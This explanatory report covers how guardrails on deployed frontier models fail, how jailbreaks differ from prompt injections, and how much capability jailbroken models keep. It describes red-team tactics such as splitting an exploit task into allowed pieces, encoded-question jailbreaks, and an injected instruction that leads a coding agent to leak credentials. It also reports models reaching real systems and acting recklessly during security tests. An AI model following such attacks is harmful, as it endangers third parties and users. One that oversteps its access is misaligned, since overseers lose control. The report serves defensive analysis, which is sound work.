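# When the guardrails of deployed frontier AI models fail: consequences, discovery and exploitation

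## What guardrails are and the two ways they are broken

Guardrails are the measures that keep a deployed AI model from giving dangerous help or obeying an attacker. This report covers large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and act on a user's behalf. Companies sell access to them to almost anyone, and some of their abilities can also be used for harm. For example, a model that finds security holes for a programmer to fix will also find them for a thief unless something stops it.

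A break is any attack that defeats a model's guardrails, and there are two kinds. In a jailbreak, the user words a request in a way that gets past the guardrails. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Both exploit gaps in particular guardrails.

### One request, four layers

A criminal might ask a model to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) for the server that holds a hospital's patient records. A security tester whom the hospital has hired to break in before a criminal does could send the same message, word for word. Anthropic classifies exploit writing as "high-risk dual use" and says the difference lies in context, meaning who does the work and under what authorization. It lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as four layers of defence against misuse.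 OpenAI describes a similar set for its Astra models.

Access rules determine which version of a model a person can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two share identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra guardrails for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, which has some of those guardrails relaxed, is available only to vetted people and organizations. Access rules rely on evidence about the person, not on what that person later types, and the evidence can be thin. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access rules break when the wrong person gets into an approved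 account, through a false application or a stolen password, and this can happen even if the model itself works perfectly.

If the user has an ordinary account, the message reaches the model. The second layer is the model's tendency to refuse, which comes from safety training. The model can weigh everything in the conversation, including tone, stated purpose and earlier requests. It has no information from outside the conversation, so it cannot verify a user's claim to be the hospital's tester. This layer breaks when the model writes the exploit.

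To measure how well this layer works on its own, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful messages across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers off. With no further instructions, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. With the system prompt (standing instructions from the company) that precedes every conversation on the claude.ai website, the figure was 99.53%, which cut failures from about one in 19 to about one in 200. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail about doing it more safely. Its reviewers were more concerned about longer conversations, where the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and was somewhat more open than its predecessor to harmful requests presented as academic work.

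The third layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity system has two stages. A probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and the system combines its judgment with the probe's to decide whether to block. When it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of forbidden exchanges, and then on attacks that its own automated attackers kept generating.

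Anthropic deliberately sets its filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". This leads to false positives, harmless requests that the guardrails block. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The question soon worked normally. By August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks.

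A classifier fails when it allows a request it should block, and it is weakest when a harmful task can be split into requests that are each allowed. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. The guardrails blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the job into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, explanations and small utilities, and never showed the model the target or the overall objective. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic predicts, but has not demonstrated, that weaker models would do about as well unaided. The exercise shows a limit of filters that judge conversations, because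 the harmful purpose did not appear in any of those ten.

The last layer, monitoring after the fact, can sometimes find misuse that earlier layers missed, because investigators can compare many conversations and accounts and the earlier layers don't. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes OpenAI's investigations into attempts to extract its models' abilities, whose coordination gave them away. Investigators can close an account and pass new examples to the people who train the classifiers, but they can't take back an answer. Monitoring fails when harm goes unnoticed, which is more likely if an attacker does the incriminating part on their own machine or with a competitor's model, where the company can't see it.

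OpenAI and Anthropic both call stacking layers in this way "defence in depth". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. If safety training failed on 5% of harmful requests and a classifier missed 1%, only one harmful request in 2,000 would get through, provided the two failed independently. Their failures aren't independent during an attack, because the attacker looks for wording that gets past both, and a request that reads like homework may do so. Access rules, classifiers and monitoring run on the company's servers, but safety training is built into the model's weights. It is therefore the only layer a hostile user has to remove from an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

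Developers began layering guardrails in response to the failures of 2022 and 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users traded role-play scripts that got it past its refusals, which were the main safeguard at the time. In 2023 researchers added checks at other points, including filters for statistically unusual text, safety reminders in the system prompt, and separate guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that read the conversation. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) now sorts defences into six stages, from cleaning the training data to a last check on the finished answer. Agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a code runner, need safeguards in more places. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in agents, adds safeguards on their memory, planning, tools and messages to other agents.

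### Who attacks and who gets hurt

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the guardrails are meant to block, such as an exploit. If the guardrails fail, the people harmed are third parties, such as a hospital and its patients, who never used the model and may not know it exists.

In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a bug report, but a stranger wrote the report and put an instruction in it for any AI that reads it. Archestra's *Prompt injection vs jailbreak* describes a case in which the hidden instruction is for a coding agent to publish the project's secret credentials. A chatbot that is fooled by an injection may give a bad summary, while an agent may carry out the instruction. The user is usually the victim, but the damage can also reach an employer or anyone whose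 details are in the user's mailbox.

The attack works because, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains, the developer's instructions and the incoming material both reach the model as natural-language text, so the model can't tell them apart by format. Developers label each kind of text by source, but the labels are only partly effective. In 2026 Willison, a programmer who has written about these attacks for years, drew attention to research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models do not reliably keep their own privileged text apart from untrusted text.

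Not everyone uses these terms this way. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using his term for jailbreaks. His definition depends on an application mixing trusted and untrusted text, so it also covers a user who types instructions meant to override the developer's. This report uses the term more narrowly, only for attacks by an outsider. Pillar Security points out that two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

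The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters in practice because the four layers were mostly built against jailbreaks. Access rules do not stop an injection, since the user is authorized to use the system. Safety training against dangerous requests may not help either, because a request like "forward this message to the following address" is a problem only when it comes from the wrong person. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" might cover injections, jailbreaks or a mixture, so a buyer has to ask which.

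### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock, and Anthropic separates them into minor, narrow and universal ones. A made-up rule with no safety purpose can illustrate the difference. Suppose a company forbids its model to reveal the endings of detective novels, and to be safe, its classifier also blocks most questions about the plot.

- A **minor** jailbreak gets the model to list the suspects in a novel. That request sat inside the safety margin, so the guardrail has failed, but the ending is still secret.
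- A **narrow** jailbreak gets the ending of one particular novel. The same trick does nothing for the next book on the shelf.
- A **universal** jailbreak is a form of words that the user can put in front of a question about any novel and get the ending.

For serious harms, companies worry most about universal attacks, because an attacker who needs help with ten steps doesn't have to find ten tricks. Definitions of "universal" vary a little. Anthropic means a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This threshold makes the term measurable but is somewhat arbitrary, since a technique that works 70% of the time doesn't count but would still be useful to a criminal.

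In the least serious cases, people disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened at all. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots on sensitive subjects, including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a strict definition, but its objection has some force, because a screenshot of an alarming topic doesn't establish that the answer would give anyone meaningful help. Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft a common scale for grading reported jailbreaks.

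### Well-aligned and still broken

Even a well-aligned model, one that reliably acts on good values and its legitimate users' wishes, can be jailbroken and still needs guardrails. It would not knowingly help a criminal, but an attacker can mislead it about the situation. In the hospital example, helping is right if the user really is the hospital's tester. If the criminal tells the same story convincingly, a model that cannot check it will also decide to help, however good its values are.

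The Trajectory Labs sessions are a purer case because the testers didn't have to lie. They withheld their purpose, and each answer was defensible given the information the model had. A prompt injection deceives the model about who is speaking, so the model follows a stranger's instructions as if they came from the user.

Some jailbreaks do reveal a defect in the model, though. If a model refuses a request and then grants it because the user calls it fiction, its judgment has failed, since the label adds no information that bears on the harm. Gullibility is an intermediate case, and training affects it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

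Developers therefore test the two properties separately. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported separate results for alignment, resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection, all better than the previous model's. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the steady alignment scores are good news, since he expects such tests to grow more misleading as models improve. That is a fair reason not to rely heavily on this one comparison, but the distinction between alignment and resistance to attack doesn't depend on it.

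Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, according to its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the character the company is training for. It makes an exception where errors would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to try manipulation. A request for an exploit arguably meets all three conditions, so Anthropic does not leave the decision to Fable 5. Until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy, the company aims to block high-risk dual-use work for every ordinary user, including the hospital's honest tester.

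## Why a broken safety layer can do more harm than a well-aligned model

Blocking the hospital's honest tester is justified only if a guardrail failure would do more harm than the block does. The harm from a failure depends mostly on what the model can do without guardrails, and much less on whether its values are good. A fair comparison therefore keeps the values the same across three cases: a very capable model with working guardrails, the same model with broken guardrails, and a model that never had the dangerous ability.

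### The same model, guarded and unguarded

Anthropic's releases come close to an experiment on this. On June 9, 2026, the company opened Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two share one underlying model, as do the 5.1 pair that followed. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, can stand in for a model that lacks the ability.

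Anthropic measured what the guardrails hold back by collecting 50 categories of Firefox crash and asking each model, five times per category, to turn a crash into a working exploit. Mythos 5, with its guardrails off, succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8 often got partway but produced a working exploit in only 8.8%. Fable 5 has no score because its classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests, and Opus 4.8 takes over when they do. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers no capability gain over Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity.

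With the guardrails intact, an attacker therefore gets roughly what Opus 4.8 would have given. Removing them completely would give the attacker about ten times as many working exploits on the Firefox task, though the gap is much smaller on some other tasks in the same set of tests.

| Task | Mythos 5, guardrails off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
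| Find a flaw in open-source software and gain some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps completed towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so the 88.4% figure is not the chance of breaking into someone's laptop. Anthropic also switched the guardrails off for these tests, whereas a real jailbreak may reduce the model's performance (the jailbreak tax). Opus 4.8 is not harmless either, since it reproduced 78% of known flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that it lacks the reasoning to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over.

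Alignment scores would not have predicted any of these gaps. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. By that measure the two models are about equally likely to misbehave on their own, although Mythos 5 is far more useful to a thief.

### What a break adds to ordinary error

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only because it had safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to a limited group and made wider release conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. When it launched Fable 5, it called the model "safe for general use" and warned that without safeguards people could use it to cause serious damage. If the safeguards fail, the public has access to a model that Anthropic judged unfit for public release without them. A weak model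 doesn't pose this risk because it is equally safe with or without safeguards.

One break doesn't show that the release was a mistake, though. Anthropic said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That plan allows for a jailbreak that takes an expert team a week, but not for one that a stranger can copy from a forum. The release also gave users the stronger model in the more than 95% of Fable sessions that never triggered the fallback.

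An attacker can choose where the harm falls, which is probably the most important difference between a broken safeguard and a model's mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-aligned model makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 10,000, and that one request in 10,000 concerns something like a hospital's servers. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100 million requests. Someone who has jailbroken the model can make every request about the hospital. Some users do target high-stakes subjects. According to WDBO, a US broadcaster, Anthropic found unnamed users seeking help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request to make a virus more harmful.

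Real mistakes are less random than those in that sum. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and these can cluster in dangerous situations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own testing. No attacker was involved in any of them, but the testers had deliberately switched off the cyber guardrails and told the models to hack, so the mistakes happened in one of the most dangerous settings.

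A successful technique also works on every copy of the model. FAR.AI, which calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key", estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5, the weakest model it tested, and would cost more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Whoever finds one can share it with thousands of others for free.

A model's mistakes repeat across copies too, since every copy has the same weights, but nobody is trying to spread them. A company that hosts its own model can also fix every copy at once, so the harm from a shared jailbreak depends on how long it stays open. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, simulated amateur attackers starting projects at random times and guardrails collapsing all at once to a universal jailbreak. With their example settings,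 the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because each project took a long time to finish, so a developer who responded within one month would be fast enough.

That reassurance depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where an attacker needs only a few requests, and they leave those cases unresolved. They also assume that releasing a jailbreak does not change how often people try. This is probably optimistic, because a working jailbreak on a public forum can attract more attempts.

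Guardrail failures are also easier to miss than ordinary model errors. A programmer who gets faulty code from a model has every reason to complain, but a thief who gets a working exploit will not report it. A user whose agent has obeyed a hidden instruction may see only a normal-looking summary.

Guardrails can even be off without their owner noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. An internal setting had disabled both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model read every message they had sent. Its staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming explained,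 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The case is good evidence that a failure can stay hidden for eleven months, but it is weak evidence that harm follows. The contractors had paid work to do, most conversations were short, and nobody had told them the filters were off.

Finally, people give models access to their systems because they believe the guardrails hold. A hospital's IT office might let an agent run commands on its servers or read staff email because of the vendor's safety record. If the office thought the agent was unreliable, it would keep the agent away from patient records, and a guardrail failure would expose less.

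The evidence for this is more indirect. Anthropic says that governments' cautious use of its models reduces the risk from misalignment, and notes that AI models do not yet have a public reputation for being highly reliable. By the same reasoning, a better reputation would bring models more access, so a break in their guardrails could do more harm. Even the developer can rely too much on its own guardrails. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, did not consider the contractor platforms, where the classifiers were off at the time. The company has since revised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low.

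### Putting numbers on the extra harm

These considerations pull in different directions, and a simple formula helps to keep track of them:

expected extra harm = number of would-be attackers × chance of obtaining a working break × capability gain × loss per success

Here the capability gain, *g*, is the rise in an attempt's chance of success over the next best tool. The formula comes from comparing an attacker's chance of success with and without the guarded model. Without it, the attacker uses the next best tool and succeeds with some probability *p*. With it, the attacker gets a working break with probability *q* and then succeeds with probability *p* + *g*. Otherwise the attacker uses the next best tool. The average chance of success with the model is (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(*p* + *g*) = *p* + *qg*, so the model adds *qg* per attacker. Multiplying *qg* by the number of attackers gives the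 extra successes, and multiplying that by the loss from each gives the harm.

If 1,000 would-be attackers each have a 1% chance of success with the tools already available, about ten will succeed whatever the company does. Suppose a working break raises each attacker's chance by two percentage points, to 3%. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Case | Chance of a break | Capability gain | Expected extra successes |
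|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails mostly hold | 1% | 2 points | 0.2 |
| A jailbreak spreads | 60% | 2 points | 12 |
| A jailbreak spreads, but a free model closes half the gap | 60% | 1 point | 6 |
| A jailbreak spreads, but a free model helps equally | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The model never had the ability | any | 0 | 0 |

If each success costs its victims $5 million, the spread of the jailbreak raises the expected extra loss from $1 million to $60 million. The model has the same weights and values in both rows. Even in the bad case, about 97% of those who get the jailbreak still fail.

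Clymer and colleagues use a fuller version, in which guardrails slow attackers down. Their risk estimate is *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. They compare the risk in a world without the AI model with the risk in a world with the guarded model. The guarded model's success curve is the unguarded model's curve with each point shifted later by the time spent evading the guardrails. If a project would take 30 days with an unguarded model and evasion adds another 60, attackers reach the same chance of success on day 90, and most will have given up by then. A universal jailbreak cuts those 60 days to almost nothing for everyone who has it.

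Guardrails can therefore do a lot of good without being unbreakable, but the simpler formula doesn't show this because it has a single "chance of a break". It also doesn't show changes in how much harm a successful attacker does, which could be included in the loss per success but are easy to forget. Anthropic's (2026) threat intelligence report measures the AI's contribution by speed, scale and depth, since a competent criminal who would have robbed one company anyway may now rob several. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the same is true of the simpler formula. It is mainly useful for showing which number a disagreement is about.

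### When a free tool is just as good

Much of the disagreement is about how much capability attackers gain by breaking a model's guardrails. If anyone can download an equally helpful model, breaking Fable 5 adds nothing, and its guardrails mostly annoy honest people. A security blogger at ai.rud.is (2026) complained that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation while models the blogger considers equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, "roam free".

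Anthropic's own testing supports part of this. In June 2026, shortly before Fable 5 was temporarily withdrawn, Amazon researchers got past its guardrails and had it identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tried weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. On that evidence, this break added almost no capability and almost no extra harm. Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker guardrails.

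The result doesn't carry over to every task, though, so the claim that "open models already do this" may be true of one task and false of another. A break in the safety layer adds little on a task where Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known flaws and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. It adds a lot where the two models scored 88.4% and 8.8%, unless a freely available model also scores near 88%. In the Chrome test, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps, while GPT-5.5, which the public could use, completed 34%. The blogger thinks GLM 5.3 might do better, but only a test on the same tasks would settle it.

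Developers try to account for other tools. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reproduces Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber ability, which counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This threshold is sensible for judging one broken safety layer, but it gives odd results if every developer relies on it. If five companies sell the same unguarded help, each can truthfully say that fixing its own model would change nothing, because the other four remain, yet fixing all five would change a great deal.

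Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore estimates both the risk its models add on top of other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The formula above estimates only the first. A result of zero means that this company's guardrails are not what protects the victim, who may still be in danger.

The next best tool also improves over time, so breaking any particular model adds less and less capability. If that tool takes a year to catch up, intact guardrails give defenders about a year to find and patch flaws before attackers get equal help. This benefit is temporary and depends on defenders using the time.

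### Skill, motives and lies

Most people who would like to cause a disaster are not able to, even with good advice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the filters on Fable 5, explains this with a simple model in which a project succeeds only if every step does. Each step has a 95% chance of success with full detail from an unguarded AI model, 50% with half the detail, and 5% with less than half. Based on the best human attacker in their tests, the researchers assumed that someone getting past the guardrails would get full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise.

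That averages 77% per step. Over ten steps the attacker succeeds about 7% of the time, against 60% with the unguarded model. Over 20 steps the figures are about 0.5% and 36%. Because the chance of failure compounds with each step, a break that gives patchy answers may be of very little use in a long project.

The steep decline comes from assuming that the attacker's luck is independent at each step. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption because the same trick works at every step. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a trick that gives full detail at every step, and otherwise gets half the detail at every step. The chance of finishing ten steps is then about 36%, five times the chance if each step were independent, with the same average quality of help.

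Physical materials are a separate obstacle, and a serious one for chemical and biological weapons. When experts tested Mythos 5 without guardrails, Anthropic found that the model's chemical attack plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that it could not solve. The model was also more useful to people who already knew more.

Other results from the same tests make attackers' lack of skill look less reassuring. Chemists with PhDs but no weapons expertise did significantly better with the model than a group who had only the internet, though one group had just seven people and the other three. In a harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that independent graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working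 days without AI. This sample is also tiny, but a lack of expertise is supposed to be what holds most attackers back, and hacking doesn't require a laboratory.

Attackers who already have skill and money deserve more attention than they get. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds focus on how much a model helps unskilled people and generally leave out advanced groups, who may be able to do the most damage. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without guardrails could significantly help well-resourced actors with biological or chemical weapons. In the formula, this case multiplies a small number of attackers by a very large loss.

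A misaligned model could pursue its own aims in any conversation, even without an attacker, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user wants, and human criminals have limited time and mostly want money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers a model that uses its access inside an AI company or a government to tamper with systems or decisions, whether because of dangerous goals or by mistake. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments probably still supported the very low rating.

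As this objection says, a misaligned model could be worse than a broken one. The comparison with a well-aligned model still holds, but it is not a ranking of all AI risks. In the formula's terms, a strongly misaligned model would be an attacker that is present in every copy and doesn't need to break the guardrails. The evidence for misuse is currently stronger, because people who want to misuse models certainly exist, whereas Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 is unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic is slightly less confident in that judgment than it was, and if the judgment is wrong, the guardrails on what users may ask would not help much.

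A well-aligned model that believes the criminal posing as the hospital's tester does as much harm as a jailbroken one. The comparison still holds, because the three cases at the start differ in ability and guardrails, not in character. The lie doesn't help the criminal if the model can't write the exploit, and Fable 5 has a classifier that can block the exploit whatever story comes with it.

A model's good values limit what an attacker can get by lying, because the attacker's story has to keep making sense. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. A universal jailbreak, as Clymer and colleagues define it, gets the same answers as unrestricted access would, so the attacker no longer needs a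 story.

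## How much ability a model keeps when its guardrails are broken

In many real jailbreaks, the prompt that gets past the guardrails also makes the model perform worse, so the attacker gets a poorer answer than the model could have given. This loss of performance is called the jailbreak tax. It lowers the capability gain in the expected-harm formula, and if it is high enough, the attacker would do better with a weaker model that has no guardrails.

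### Why the tax once reassured developers

Early papers on jailbreaks often reported attacks that worked nearly every time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) argued that many of these figures were inflated. The researchers collected forbidden questions that call for specific harmful information and built an automated grader to score how useful each answer was. The grader agreed closely with human judges, and both rated the jailbreaks well below what older methods had suggested. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

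Dangerous answers are hard to grade because nobody can easily check whether a set of bomb instructions would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects with known right answers, such as mathematics, then jailbreaking them and grading their answers. All eight jailbreaks they tested got the models to do mathematics again, but accuracy fell by anywhere from almost none to 92%, depending on the method.

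The finding that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse was mostly good news for developers. Better classifiers push attackers towards more elaborate disguises for their requests. If those disguises spoil the answers, a better classifier both blocks more attacks and makes the successful ones less useful. But Nikolić and colleagues had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are weak by current standards, and it wasn't clear that the loss of ability would last as models improved.

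### Measuring the loss

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) tested how much ability five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, keep when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced attackers, either outsiders whom Anthropic pays to report weaknesses or testers at the British and American government institutes. In 19 of the 28, the attacker encodes the question, so the model has to decode it before answering. The other nine use other methods, such as role play.

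The researchers used harmless questions from five multiple-choice tests of biology and other sciences as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge an attacker would want. They combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking for the answer and kept only the best score, since a real attacker would also try several.

They report the loss as relative degradation, the share of its normal score that a model loses:

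relative degradation = 1 − (score with the jailbreak ÷ score without it)

Haiku 4.5 normally scores 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the 28 jailbreaks, it scored 39.1%. That is a drop of 25.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of its normal score.

This measure probably understates the loss for weak models. Each test question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Haiku 4.5's margin over guessing fell from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of nearly two thirds.

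### Stronger models lose less

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6.3% |
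| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The models in between follow the same trend, with average losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' scores. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without the extra thinking time, so part of its resilience comes from thinking for longer.

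Most of the ability that the strongest model still lost was on one test, CloningScenarios. Without that test, its average loss would be about 3.5%. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have only 33 questions, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

Decoding ability explains much of the trend. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in the transcripts the researchers checked, models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks that don't use a code stopped causing large losses even earlier, and from Sonnet 4 onwards they mostly reduced performance by less than 10%.

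An attacker cares less about the percentage lost than about whether the jailbroken model still beats the alternatives. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, by 13 points on GPQA Diamond but only about one point on WMDP Bio. At least on questions like these, an attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the stronger model than to use the weaker one normally. On CloningScenarios, however, the jailbreak wiped out the newer model's improvement over its predecessor. Opus 4.6 normally scored 21 points higher than Opus 4.5 on that test, but once jailbroken it fell slightly below the older model's normal score.

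Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' scores with and without thinking first. Thinking added about one point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. One possible reason is that decoding and reasoning compete for the same capacity, but the researchers didn't test this, and with only five tests they call the pattern suggestive.

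The loss of ability that jailbreaks cause might still protect people if the attacks that get past the classifiers also made the model's answers worse. This is roughly true for most of the 28 jailbreaks. Most never get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and some elaborate ones that often get through reduce the model's ability by about a third.

The strongest automated attack is the exception. On the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests through and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the reduction was 2%. Versions of the attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not make the answers any worse. The main difficulty for an attacker is finding a version that works. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on attacks reducing a model's ability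 when they argue that the model is safe to release.

### What multiple-choice questions miss

The conclusion rests only on Anthropic's models, and all the researchers work for Anthropic. The company has little to gain from announcing that its models stay capable when jailbroken, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the result. Other companies' models might behave differently, although the researchers expect the same trend.

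A bigger problem is that real projects, unlike single multiple-choice questions, take many steps, and small losses add up. The step-by-step model in *Constitutional Classifiers* gives an unguarded AI model a 95% chance of completing each step, so it finishes a ten-step project about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak cuts the chance at each step by 7.7%, to about 88%, the chance of finishing falls to about 27%. With Haiku 4.5's loss of 33.1%, it falls to about 1%. This is only an illustration, because a test score isn't the chance of completing a step in a laboratory, and an attacker who can check each answer and ask again would lose less.

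Zhu and colleagues ran one preliminary experiment on longer tasks. They used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, which doesn't refuse requests, as an agent that searched the web, handed out subtasks to other agents and wrote answers to open-ended biology tasks. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, which would bring it down to about 35%, and the losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. Even the strong automated attack hurt the agent's performance much more than it had hurt multiple-choice performance, although the researchers attribute this to how they had adapted the attack.

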